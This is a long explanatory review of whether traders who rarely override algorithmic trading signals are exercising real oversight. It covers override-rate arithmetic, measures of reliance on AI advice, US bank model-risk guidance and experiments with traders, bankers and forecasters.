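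On Monday's list, the manager's click could serve the same purpose. If the bad XYZ order loses a lot of money, the firm can produce a record that a named person approved it at 9:04. The firm can't pass on its legal duties, because ESMA holds investment firms responsible for their algorithms, including those they buy, but the manager could still lose a bonus or a job. Elish's main cases come from aviation and nuclear power, so they don't show that this happens often in trading. They do suggest that any firm that calls its traders the final safeguard has reason to ask whether it gave them enough time and information to deserve the blame.

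### Agreement and deference

Defenders of the trader reply that a trader can agree with a good model without deferring to it. One trader might study a stock on Sunday, decide to buy it, and find on Monday that the model proposes the same trade. Another might approve the trade without having read anything about the stock. The firm would record both decisions as approvals, even though only the second trader deferred to the model.

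In this simple form, the reply doesn't explain a follow-through rate of 97%. Suppose the model and the manager are each right about the direction of a share 52% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 27% of trades and both wrong on 23%, so they will agree on only about half. Raising the manager's accuracy to 60% barely changes this. Two forecasters with signals this weak can't agree 97 times in 100 unless they use much the same information or one follows the other.

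A better version of the reply is that the manager leaves the forecasting to the model and judges separately whether each forecast is safe to use. The manager checks for a broken leg, such as a takeover, or for bad data, such as an impossible figure in the accounts. If the model and its data are good, most signals will have no such problem, and a careful manager will let nearly all of them through.

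The EDPS's definitions make too little room for the value of checks that find no faults. The EDPS calls oversight effective when human involvement has a "tangible, positive impact" on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. A manager who carefully checked a year of faultless signals would have prevented nothing, and so would seem to fail this test. But the firm might have had good reason to pay for those checks, because nobody knew at the start of the year that the signals would all be sound.

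The ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection* (2023), last updated in March 2023, is better on this point. The ICO warns that decisions may count as solely automated when reviewers are "routinely agreeing" with the system and also "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs, so routine agreement alone isn't enough. The ICO is now revising its guidance, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still lists the new documents on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

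Many trading desks would struggle to meet the second half of that condition if it applied to them. A manager who compares XYZ's accounts with last quarter's, finds nothing wrong and clicks "approve" leaves the same record as one who only clicks. The ICO wants reviewers to be able to explain why they accepted a result as well as why they rejected one. If a firm asks for reasons only when a trader overrides the model, it will have three explanations for every 100 signals, and none for the 97 approvals that the critics are asking about.

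## The view that the follow-through rate alone cannot settle the question

Others think a 97% follow-through rate supports neither the defenders nor the critics of rare overrides, because the rate depends on both how many bad signals the model produces and how the trader responds to them.

### What goes into the rate

A signal is a recognisable error if a competent trader could have known it was bad from information available at the time. The XYZ order with the misplaced decimal point is one. Every other signal counts here as sound, even if it later loses money because, say, XYZ's main factory burns down.

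Three quantities determine the follow-through rate. The first, e, is the share of signals that are recognisable errors. The catch rate, c, is the share of those errors that the trader overrides, and the false override rate, f, is the share of sound signals that the trader overrides. Then:

follow-through rate = 1 − [e × c + (1 − e) × f]

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a desk receives 1,000 signals a month, of which 2%, or 20, are recognisable errors. An alert trader who catches 80% of the errors stops 16 of them. If the trader also wrongly overrides 1% of the 980 sound signals, that adds about 10 overrides, for a total of 26 and a follow-through rate of 97.4%. A second trader who overrides 26 signals at random without reading any of them has the same follow-through rate, but stops only about 0.5 errors a month on average.

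The number of errors would not be enough to tell these traders apart. With 20 errors and 26 overrides, a trader could have caught all 20 errors and refused six sound signals, or caught none and refused 26 sound signals. But the follow-through rate does limit how many errors a trader could have caught. A trader who made five overrides that month caught at most five of the 20 errors, or 25%, and a trader who made no overrides caught none. Critics are therefore right about a desk with no overrides if they can show that recognisable errors reached it. The desk's own records may not help them, because traders don't record errors they fail to notice.

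The share of correct decisions is hardly a better measure. A trader who approved all 1,000 signals would be right about the 980 sound ones and score 98%, while the alert trader would score 98.6%. Errors are so rare in this example that catching 16 of them barely changes the score, although a single error could lose more money than the rest of the month's trades earned.

### When the model gets worse

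Suppose a data supplier changes its file format without warning, and the share of recognisable errors rises from 2% to 10%. If the alert trader's habits stay the same, the desk's follow-through rate drops to 91.1%, while the random trader's rate does not change.

| Trader (illustrative figures) | Errors in 1,000 signals | Overrides | Errors caught | Follow-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 26 | 16 | 97.4% |
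| Random | 20 | 26 | 0.5 | 97.4% |
| Alert | 100 | 89 | 80 | 91.1% |
| Random | 100 | 26 | 2.6 | 97.4% |

Rearranging the formula shows why:

override rate = f + e × (c − f)

The random trader overrides errors and sound signals equally often, so c equals f, the last term is zero, and the number of errors does not affect the override rate. The better a trader is at telling errors from sound signals, the more the override rate will rise when the model deteriorates. A change in the rate is therefore more informative than its level. If a desk followed 97.4% of its signals both before and during a month of corrupted data, its managers should ask why the rate did not change.

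But a drop in follow-through doesn't prove the trader was alert. In a turbulent month, a nervous trader might refuse 73 sound signals instead of 10 and also end up at 91.1%, even though the model was working as well as before. To interpret the drop, the firm needs separate evidence that the model got worse, such as the supplier's admission that its files were faulty. The calculation also assumes that the alert trader still catches 80% of errors when there are five times as many, and a tired or hurried person might not.

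### How little a few hundred signals prove

These examples treat the rates as known, but a firm has to estimate them from a limited number of signals. A portfolio manager who receives sixty proposals every Monday receives 300 in five weeks. Even if the manager overrides none of them, the long-run override rate could still be as high as about 1%, because someone with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of going 300 signals without an override.

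An attentive manager with a good model could easily have such a run. If only 0.5% of signals were recognisable errors, and the manager caught 80% of them and refused 0.2% of the sound ones, the override rate would be about 0.6%. This manager would get through 300 signals without a single override about one time in six. (These figures are also illustrative.)

A firm can measure the catch rate more directly by seeding errors, which means inserting deliberately faulty signals in a test that places no real orders. If a trader catches 16 out of 20, the best estimate of the catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92% by the Wilson method. If the trader caught 160 out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%.

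Even a small test with 20 seeded errors can distinguish a careful trader from one who refuses signals at random, though not a good trader from a mediocre one. A trader who refused 2.6% of signals at random would catch three or more of the 20 errors only about once in 70 tests.

All of these ranges assume that the signals are independent, which is often false. If one corrupted file spoils 20 signals on the same morning and the manager spots the problem, the firm will record 20 catches, even though the manager noticed only one problem. A firm that counted them separately would be far too confident about how the manager would handle the next problem.

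### What an override is worth

A firm could instead ask whether the overrides made money. The value of an override is the desk's actual result minus the result it would have had by following the signal. Suppose XYZ trades at $50, the model proposes buying 40,000 shares for $2 million, and the manager buys only 10,000. If the price then falls by 1%, the desk loses $5,000 instead of $20,000, so the override was worth $15,000. If the price rises by 1%, the desk makes $5,000 instead of $20,000, so the override cost it $15,000. To calculate this for every override, the firm needs a model-only record, a running account of what it would have earned by following every signal.

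Any single result is mostly luck. As an illustration, suppose a trader's overrides gain 5 basis points on average (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), which is $1,000 on the proposed XYZ order. Individual results vary widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 100 basis points, or $20,000. Statisticians judge whether an average could be luck with the t-statistic, which divides it by its standard error, and they commonly look for a value of about 2. After n overrides:

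t = 5 ÷ (100 ÷ √n) = √n ÷ 20

So t reaches 2 when n is 1,600. At 26 overrides a month, the trader would need just over five years.

Even 1,600 overrides is an optimistic estimate, because luck will push the measured average above or below 5 basis points. A trader with this much skill has only about an even chance of reaching the threshold by then. For a four-in-five chance, the trader would need roughly 3,200 overrides, which would take more than ten years. After the first year, the same trader would have almost a one-in-five chance of showing an average loss. The firm would probably have replaced the model, and perhaps the trader, before it had enough data.

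The less often a trader overrides the model, the longer the firm must wait to learn whether the overrides help, which is a problem for those who defend rare overrides. At three a month, 1,600 overrides would take 44 years. A firm can pool the overrides of many traders, but it will then learn only about the average trader. The calculation is also unreliable if a few overrides matter far more than the rest, such as one that stops an order a hundred times too large.

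Judging each override by what the trader could have known avoids some of this waiting. The misplaced decimal point was an error whether XYZ's shares rose or fell that week, and a colleague could confirm it the same afternoon by checking the company's accounts. This works for bad data and missed takeovers, but when a manager refuses a trade because the market felt nervous, the firm has little evidence to judge the decision by except the results.

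### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who study how people use AI advice face the same problem. One of their simplest measures is the agreement fraction, the share of a person's final decisions that match the AI's, which is close to the follow-through rate. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and pointed out that neither measure shows whether people were right to agree with the AI.

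Some proposals specify how much to trade, so a person can accept part of the advice. *Weight of advice*, a measure covered in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), is how far someone moves towards the advice. A manager who planned to buy 10,000 XYZ shares, saw the model propose 40,000 and settled on 25,000 has moved halfway. This measure describes a resized order better than a yes-or-no count does, but it doesn't show whether moving halfway was wise.

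Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers usually ask for a person's own answer, then show the AI's answer and let the person revise. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments. Many researchers then calculate two figures, using only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both, which amount to the following:

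- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the AI was right and the person was wrong, the share in which the person switched.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Two hypothetical managers, Anna and Ben, each review 200 proposals and at first disagree with the model about 100 of them. The model is right in 60 of these disagreements and wrong in 40. Anna gives way in all 60 cases where the model is right and in 24 where it is wrong. Ben gives way in 44 cases where the model is right and in all 40 where it is wrong. Both end up agreeing with the model on 184 of the 200 proposals, so both have an agreement fraction of 92% and a switch fraction of 84%. But Anna's relative self-reliance is 40%, because she keeps her own correct judgment in 16 of the 40 cases where the model is wrong, while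 Ben's is zero because he never does.

The reason for leaving out cases of initial agreement, according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), is that nobody can infer whether a person relied on the AI if the person's first answer already matched the AI's. Ten of the 22 experiments left these cases out. Another ten used an older approach, which counts any correct final decision as appropriate reliance, even if the person had reached it before seeing the advice. Under the older approach, a trader who approved everything from a model that was right 98% of the time would be scored as relying on it appropriately 98% of the time.

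Even a measure of appropriate reliance can mislead if it combines following good advice and overriding bad advice in one score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations had not measurably improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

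On a trading desk, where most signals are sound, the effect could be worse. Suppose the alert trader from the earlier example gets a new screen that makes the model's proposals more persuasive. Needless refusals fall from about ten a month to five, and errors caught fall from 16 to 12. The trader's share of correct decisions rises slightly, because the drop in needless refusals is larger than the drop in errors caught, but four more bad orders reach the market. A firm should therefore report the catch rate and the false override rate separately.

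Trading firms would have to adapt the laboratory method in other ways. Asking managers for their own forecast of XYZ before they see the model's would achieve little, since two weak forecasters disagree about half the time. Asking whether they know of any news or data problem that makes this week's XYZ forecast unsafe would be more useful. Doing this for all sixty proposals would take up much of Monday, but a firm could do it for a random sample. A firm that adopts the laboratories' measures should also be careful about relying on their results, because 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

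### What US bank regulators said about override rates

For fifteen years, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gave US banks explicit advice on how to interpret a high override rate, in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The regulators expected people to ignore, alter or reverse the output of virtually any model at times. They told banks to document these overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track how they performed. They said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, often signaled that the model "needs revision or redevelopment".

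The regulators were assuming that a high override rate usually comes from a high e in the formula, meaning the model makes many errors. It could also come from a high f, if traders distrust a good model. Tracking how the overrides perform would help a bank tell which was the cause, if there were enough overrides to judge.

The regulators didn't say what a low rate meant, but they warned banks not to rely on a model's users to find its faults. Users may not bother to challenge a model that hardly affects their own results, or may think changing it would be too much trouble. They are also less likely to question an output that benefits them, and may believe a model is safe just because it has been making money. A trader whose bonus depends on the model's profits has even more reason to leave it alone after a good year.

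In the same guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC treated a close match between a model's output and that of a benchmark model as evidence in the model's favour, but warned against "a false degree of comfort". A trader's agreement deserves at least as much caution, because the trader has usually seen the model's answer before giving an opinion.

On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance omits the paragraph on overrides. The closest passage says that a model which no longer performs as expected may need "overlays" (adjustments to its output), other changes or redevelopment. Banks can still track overrides, but the guidance no longer tells them to or explains what a high rate might mean.

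The new text is also less strict. The agencies expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank just for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also planned to ask for information about how banks use AI.

The April guidance leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own). In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, mainly about these systems, that uses the term "super intelligence" for what the agency previously called AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the framework sets no new requirements for banks. The framework distinguishes a person who approves an action beforehand from one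 who monitors the system and has the authority and "practical ability to intervene". It also suggests that banks monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

A bank's XYZ model, which only forecasts returns from numerical data, would therefore normally fall under the April guidance. If the bank added a language model that read the news and proposed trades, examiners could use the November framework for that part. Neither document applies to an independent hedge fund running the same two models.

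## Whether overrides improve trading results

The most direct way to test whether overrides make money is to compare a trading desk's actual results with what the model would have earned on its own. None of the studies closest to trading did this for a working desk. Researchers have instead set up artificial markets, given bankers an AI's risk ratings to accept or change, and compared whole funds. Much depends on whether the people in each study knew anything the model didn't.

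### Robots with an off switch

In *Humans in charge of trading robots* (2024), Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues quote a trader's advice that it is "seldom a good idea to manually override a model". They ran 17 sessions at two Australian universities, in which 137 participants traded a single stock in groups of about eight. Each share paid a random dividend averaging 50 cents after each of 15 periods and then became worthless, so it was worth $7.50 at the start and 50 cents less after each period. Participants knew this, but people in such markets regularly push the price far above the share's value before it crashes.

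In four sessions, everyone traded by hand. In the other 13, participants could also launch simple robots that followed fixed rules and did not learn, such as one that bought from anybody willing to sell for less than $5. In seven of the 13 sessions, participants could stop a robot at any time. In three, a robot ran until the period ended, and in the remaining three, participants also paid a penalty if they took too long to launch one.

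The bubbles were as large with robots as without them, and the off switch made no clear difference either, though participants used it. In an average period, a group that could stop its robots started about 11 and stopped about nine. The researchers had expected that choosing a rule in advance would make people think harder about what the share was worth, especially if they couldn't change their minds, and that prices would then stay closer to that value.

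Participants earned more if they launched more robots but still did much of their trading by hand. This is the study's most encouraging result for human involvement, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a single statistical model, fitted to 90 observations, that explained only about 9% of the variation in earnings. No measure of robot use was significantly correlated with earnings on its own. Asparouhova and colleagues suggest that some people may simply be good at both choosing robots and trading by hand. A manual trade also isn't necessarily an override, since a participant could leave a robot running and buy or sell for some other reason.

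The share in the experiment paid the same dividends however people traded it, so one participant could earn more only if others in the group earned less. The results can therefore show who earned more, but not whether giving everyone an off switch made them better off on average.

Manual trading did seem to help steady prices. Sudden price drops were less likely in trades that involved a manual order, although small manual orders that triggered a trade made sudden rises more likely. Sessions that penalised people for not using robots had significantly more sudden price rises and drops than sessions without robots. Traders who steady prices may benefit everyone in the market without earning more for their own firms.

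### A market with no news

Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023) studied something closer to a trader with a veto in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, because their participants could reject an algorithm's individual decisions. The 409 participants, mostly students at the University of Pisa, traded three invented shares on their own phones or computers for three weeks. Prices changed every eight hours. Participants spent one week trading alone and another with an algorithm, then chose whether to use the algorithm in the third week. Each received the value of their portfolio from one randomly chosen week.

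Each share had a hidden state, which was either good (its price rose 70% of the time) or bad (its price rose 30% of the time). The state had an 80% chance of staying the same from one price change to the next, so a share that had just risen was more likely to rise again. The best algorithm calculated the probability that each share was in its good state, then bought or kept the share if this was above 50% and sold or avoided it otherwise.

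Even this algorithm correctly predicted the next price change only 54.8% of the time. A share in its good state rises 70% of the time, which usually leads the algorithm to buy or keep it, and the chance of another rise is then 62% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). In the other 30% of cases the share falls, which usually leads the algorithm to sell, but the chance of another fall is only 38%. The overall success rate is therefore 0.7 × 62% + 0.3 × 38%, or 54.8%, and it is the same for a share in its bad state. No strategy could do better on average, because nothing else in the market helped to predict prices.

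Many investors do the reverse, selling shares that have risen and keeping those that have fallen, a habit economists call the disposition effect. An investor who always did this would be right 45.2% of the time. Gaudeul and Giannetti scored participants from −1 (always doing the opposite of the best strategy) to +1 (always following it). They also tested a passive algorithm that never traded. They made two versions of each algorithm, one binding and one that participants could override.

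| Algorithm | Trading score in week 1 | Decisions overridden | Chose it for week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | – | – |
| Passive, binding | 0.132 | – | 27.4% |
| Passive, with override | 0.166 | 12.0% | 37.0% |
| Best, binding | 0.554 | – | 39.6% |
| Best, with override | 0.320 | 21.9% | 43.4% |

(The binding version of the best algorithm scored well below 1 because it made the decisions only in every second round.)

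Compared with trading alone, the best algorithm improved the score by 0.535 when it was binding but only 0.301 when participants could override it, so allowing overrides removed more than two-fifths of the benefit. Participants followed the best algorithm's decisions 78% of the time and the passive algorithm's 88%, so they rejected the best one's decisions almost twice as often. An ideal trader would never have overridden the best algorithm and would often have overridden the passive one. A manager who saw only the follow-through rates might have concluded that the passive algorithm was better.

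The participants had little chance of noticing the harm from the veto. With success rates of 54.8% and 45.2%, the drop in score from 0.554 to 0.320 lowers the share of correct decisions by only about 1.1 percentage points. Each participant made 63 decisions a week, so the veto lost them less than one correct decision a week.

People liked having the veto, which is the strongest argument for it in this experiment, but it attracted too few extra users to make up for the worse trading. If everyone who chose the best algorithm for the third week had the average score of its first-week users, and everyone else had the average score of people trading alone, the overall average would be about 0.23 with the binding version and 0.15 with the veto. About 70% of people, rather than 43%, would have had to choose the veto version for it to match the binding one. These estimates are rough because people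 who choose an algorithm may use it differently from people who are assigned one.

Luck also influenced who chose the algorithm. Of the participants whose results when trading alone were in the top quarter, 31% chose it, compared with 46% of those in the bottom quarter. Those results were mostly chance, since even the best possible strategy was right only 55% of the time. A professional whose first few overrides happen to make money could become overconfident in the same way.

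The experiment's invented market had no takeovers, lawsuits or faulty data, and the best algorithm already used all the useful information, so an override could succeed only by luck. The experiment therefore measures how much needless overrides cost, but it doesn't show how often a firm's traders would have a good reason to refuse a trade.

### Bankers with the final say

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied professionals instead of students. They trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past personal loans to predict which borrowers would default, and its predictions were correct for 73% of the loans held back for testing. Then 27 experienced bankers at a large German savings bank each assessed ten loans as possible investments for the bank's customers. For each loan, the banker rated the risk on a seven-level scale and advised for or against investing,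 then saw the AI's risk rating and could revise both answers. The researchers picked two recommendations per banker at random and paid €10 for each correct one.

The bankers' final risk ratings differed from the AI's by an average of 0.93 levels, and their final advice on whether to invest matched the AI's in 70% of the 270 cases. They disagreed with the AI far more often than a desk that follows 97% of its signals does, but some of the disagreement may have been unintentional because the bankers saw only the AI's risk rating, not its recommendation.

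Despite this disagreement, the bankers' final advice was right only 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, a gap small enough to be chance. With only 27 bankers, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2, so Yang and colleagues are a little too reassuring when they conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. They also note that the comparison depends on the particular 24 loans they used.

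The figures also suggest that when the bankers disagreed with the AI, they were right slightly less than half the time. They disagreed in about 81 cases, and because a loan either defaults or doesn't, exactly one side was right each time. If the AI's accuracy was measured on the same loans, the 3-point gap means that the bankers were right in about 36 of these cases and the AI in about 45.

One likely reason is that the bankers had no information beyond the seven facts about each loan that the AI used, such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan. They had never met the borrowers and could not phone them. Meehl and others had found similar results when experts could revise a formula's answer.

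In the second part of the study, the bank's customers received advice on ten of the loans and decided whether to invest. They followed the advice more closely when they knew that a banker had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier loans, which left them better off. Both versions of the advice were right about seven of the ten loans. A follow-up experiment suggested that people found the banker's involvement emotionally reassuring. Investors might be similarly reassured by a fund manager who signs off every trade, even if this never improves the trades.

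In June 2026, *Management Science* published *Commentary by Dr. Hans-Paul Bürkner* (Bürkner, 2026), in which the former chair of the Boston Consulting Group comments on the study.

### Comparing clients and funds

Comparing real investment returns avoids the artificiality of an experiment but makes it harder to tell what caused any difference. The investor Joel Greenblatt's firm, Formula Investing, ranked US shares by a fixed formula and offered two kinds of account, which he describes in *Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market* (Greenblatt, 2012). The firm made the trades in professionally managed accounts, while clients with self-managed accounts made some of their own choices about which of the top-ranked shares to buy or sell.

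Over the first two years, the professionally managed accounts gained 84.1% and the self-managed ones 59.4%, according to GuruFocus' *Joel Greenblatt*. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, gained 62.7%. Clients who chose among the formula's picks therefore lost its whole advantage over the market.

The comparison is a good reason to be suspicious of casual overrides, but it doesn't show how much of the 25-point gap they caused. Clients chose which kind of account to open. Those who wanted to pick shares may also have been more inclined to sell in a panic or chase recent winners, and they might have done badly with any strategy. The figures also cover only two years, and the firm had an interest in showing that its managed accounts were worth paying for.

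Hedge funds provide a longer record. *Man vs. machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared systematic funds with discretionary ones, where managers decide, and found that the two groups performed similarly between 1996 and 2014 after adjusting for risk. *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?* (LeCompte) reports figures from a 2016 draft of the study, which covered 9,137 funds, for alpha, the return after fees and after adjusting for well-known sources of risk. Among funds that invest mainly in shares, systematic ones had an alpha of 1.1% a year and discretionary ones 1.2%. Among macro funds, which bet on things like currencies and interest rates, the figures were 4.9% and 1.6%, but the systematic funds' returns were also much more volatile.

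These averages don't support the idea that human judgement generally ruins investment results, at least for shares. They are also weak evidence about overrides, because the researchers called a fund systematic if its description contained a word such as "algorithm", "model" or "computer". A manager at one of these funds might still have refused trades, and a discretionary manager might have relied heavily on a model without advertising it. Harvey and colleagues also had industry ties, as Harvey has advised the hedge fund firm Man Group since 2005.

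In *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025) looked at funds' holdings instead of their descriptions. They trained a neural network to predict share returns from company data, more than 2 million financial filings and 697 million news articles. They then gave each US mutual fund a score, which was higher the more the fund departed from its benchmark index by holding more of the shares with high predicted returns and less of those with low ones. In a January 2026 version of the paper, the tenth of funds with the highest scores beat the tenth with the lowest by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjusting for risk.

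This does not prove that funds should follow their models, because the network belonged to the researchers and the funds never saw its signals. A manager could match the signals by reading company accounts carefully, and a manager who scored badly may have had no model to override. Still, there is some evidence that the measure picks up real use of machine learning, since funds that described themselves as AI funds scored higher than similar funds, as did funds at firms with more AI specialists on staff.

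Hu and colleagues also found a hint that judgement helps. Strategies based on machine learning usually require a lot of trading, which is expensive, but the high-scoring funds traded relatively little. The researchers credit managers who know how to combine the signals with their own expertise. Those managers might have refused trades whose costs would exceed the expected profit. But software can estimate trading costs too, so a program could have done the same job. The holdings data can't show which happened.

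### Unpredictable trades are not overrides

In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) trained a neural network on the past behaviour of 1,706 US mutual funds. For each share a fund held, the network predicted whether the manager would buy more, sell some or leave the holding alone in the next quarter. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 52% for guessing each manager's most common action. The study does not show that overrides make money, though it could easily be mistaken for evidence that they do.

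The managers whose trades were hardest to predict beat the most predictable managers by 0.79% over the following year. Cohen told Bloomberg, in an article carried by Advisor Perspectives, that the trades the network couldn't predict "are where genuine alpha lives". A trader might conclude that good managers beat the model by departing from it.

But the network predicted managers' behavior, not prices. It never recommended a trade, so nobody could override it. A manager might refuse every proposal to buy airline shares, whatever the firm's model forecasts. Cohen's network would soon predict those refusals, even though they are overrides. Another manager might follow a new trading model exactly and buy shares the fund had never traded before. Those trades could be hard to predict even though the manager overrode nothing.

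It's also unclear why the less predictable managers did better. Discussing the study at a December 2025 conference, the finance professor Jonathan Reuter doubted that unpredictable trades are a sign of effort (Reuter 2025, *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*). He pointed out that some managers have to trade because clients are adding or withdrawing money, which could make their trades easier to predict and also lower their returns. A fund that drifts into a different type of share might be less predictable and temporarily beat its peers, even if its manager has no special skill.

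### Lenders and shopkeepers

The cleanest test of overrides would randomly assign who may make them. Two field experiments outside trading came close to this. In one, *Machine + Man* (2020), Costello, Down and Mehta studied lenders who used a machine-generated credit model. A randomly chosen group could adjust the model's output with a slider. Their lending turned out better than that of lenders without the slider, which suggests that they knew useful things about borrowers that the model did not capture.

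Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car-parts retailer where software recommended what to stock and merchants could overrule it. The merchants' overrides reduced profits by nearly 6% overall, but increased profits on products in the growth stage, when there was little sales history for the software to learn from.

Traders have fewer opportunities than lenders to benefit from what they know. If a lender hears that a borrower has lost its biggest customer, that knowledge can stay useful until the loan is due. When the same news about XYZ becomes public, the price may adjust before the portfolio manager reviews the Monday list. Trading on the news before it is public may be illegal insider dealing. A trader's advantage over the model therefore usually comes from public information missing from the model's data, such as Sunday night's takeover, or from noticing an obvious mistake in that data.

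The car parts retailer's experience suggests that overrides may also help when the model has little relevant data. A company that listed its shares two months ago has almost no price history, and a model trained on older companies may forecast its returns badly. A manager who has studied the business could reasonably refuse more of the model's trades in that share than in XYZ. But a sharp fall in the price of a long-established share is not by itself a reason to override, because the model's historical data probably includes many such falls.

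### How far to depart from the model

Even a trader with something to add should often change a trade instead of refusing it. Statisticians have a standard formula for combining two forecasts. Let m be the size of the model's typical error, p the size of the manager's, and r the correlation between the two, which is close to 1 if the model and the manager tend to be wrong in the same way at the same time. If neither is consistently too high or too low, the best combined forecast gives the manager's view this weight:

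weight = (m² − r × m × p) ÷ (m² + p² − 2 × r × m × p)

Suppose the model's weekly forecasts for XYZ are typically wrong by 4 percentage points and the manager's by 5. If r is 0.5, the best combined forecast gives the manager's view a weight of 6 ÷ 21, about 29%. So a less accurate forecaster can still improve on the model, as long as the two make different mistakes. If r is 0.8, the weight drops to zero and the manager should leave the forecast alone. r will often be high, because neither the model nor the manager can predict most of the news that moves a share in a given week. The German bankers, who had the same facts as the AI, were probably in a similar position.

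Now suppose the model forecasts a 2% rise in XYZ, the manager expects no change, and r is 0.5. The combined forecast is a rise of about 1.4%. If the fund sizes its trades in proportion to its forecasts, the manager should cut the order from 40,000 shares to about 28,600. Refusing the order would discard most of the information in the model's forecast.

After the takeover announcement, though, the manager should cancel the order, because the model's forecast is no longer worth including in an average. If a misplaced decimal point caused the order, cutting it by 29% would still leave the fund buying 28,600 shares by mistake.

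People don't naturally distinguish between these cases. INFORMS's *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI* describes research by Balakrishnan and others on "naïve advice-weighting", which found that people tend to blend their own prediction with the AI's unless something prompts them to do otherwise. A manager with this habit might cut the XYZ order to 20,000 shares in both cases, which is too large a cut for a difference of opinion and too small for a takeover.

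A firm could discourage this by letting managers make small adjustments freely but asking for a specific, checkable reason, such as an agreed takeover, before they cancel or reverse a trade. A feeling that the market is nervous would not be enough. The idea is untested on trading desks. The Pisa experiment, for example, compared people who could reject an algorithm's decisions with people who couldn't, but did not test limits on how far people could depart from those decisions.

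## Whether traders notice when the model is wrong

A manager has to notice a takeover or a misplaced decimal point before cancelling an order because of it. Most of the evidence on whether people notice such things comes from students and online volunteers playing for small sums, not from professionals trading real money. Field studies of machine-learning trading firms, such as those by the sociologists Christian Borch and Bo Hee Min, can describe how traders work with their models, but an observer on a trading floor can't easily count the bad signals that nobody noticed. Experimenters can, because they know which answers are wrong.

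### Bad signals and missing signals

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two mistakes that automation bias can cause: acting on wrong advice (an error of commission) and failing to act because the system raised no alert (an error of omission).

Approving the XYZ order with the misplaced decimal point is an error of commission. For an error of omission, suppose the price feed for another share the fund owns freezes on Friday without setting off an alarm. The real price is falling, but the model's data shows no change, so it generates no signal. The share won't be on the list the manager works through on Monday. The desk will record neither a signal nor an override, so the mistake won't affect the follow-through rate.

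Experiments provide much more evidence about errors of commission (following a wrong answer) than errors of omission (missing a problem the computer didn't flag). In most experiments, the computer gives an answer for every case, so participants never have to notice that one is missing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study. This gap matters most for desks where traders wait for an alert before they look at anything.

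### Students forecasting share prices

The closest experiment to a trading desk is probably in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2024). They showed 288 students at Osaka University charts of a year's prices for unnamed S&P 500 companies and asked them to forecast each price 30 days later. The students then saw an algorithm's forecast and gave a final answer. About half had a good algorithm, whose forecasts were wrong by 4.9% on average, and the rest had a bad one, which was wrong by 18.4%. Tse and colleagues told the students these averages.

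Students who went straight to the main task moved about halfway from their own forecast to the algorithm's when they were free to enter any number. They moved 51% of the way when the algorithm was good and 47% when it was bad. They knew the algorithm's accuracy but not their own.

Other students first made ten practice forecasts and learned that their own average error was about 8%. Those with the bad algorithm then moved their forecasts only 17% of the way towards the algorithm's, but even this was too much weight to give it. In a version of the task where they had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's, they chose the bad algorithm's about a fifth of the time, and their average error rose from 6.6% to 7.8%.

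Students in the experiment relied too much on the bad algorithm. Practice made those with the good algorithm rely on it less, though they had just learned that it was better than they were. In the version where they had to pick, they chose its forecast 48% of the time, compared with 62% among students who hadn't practised. Tse and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but also suggest that the students who hadn't practised had underestimated themselves.

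The experiment tested whether people discount a model that is bad overall, which is easier than finding the one bad signal in a list of sixty. It still suggests that telling portfolio managers how accurate the model is will achieve little unless they also know how accurate their own judgement is. Few managers will know this if they see the model's forecast before making their own.

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, published by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues in June 2026, describes an experiment on AI price estimates, though for used cars rather than financial assets. The 200 online participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers had tampered with the AI's data so that it was right only half the time. On average, each participant switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once and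 from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times, so the advice made their answers slightly less accurate overall.

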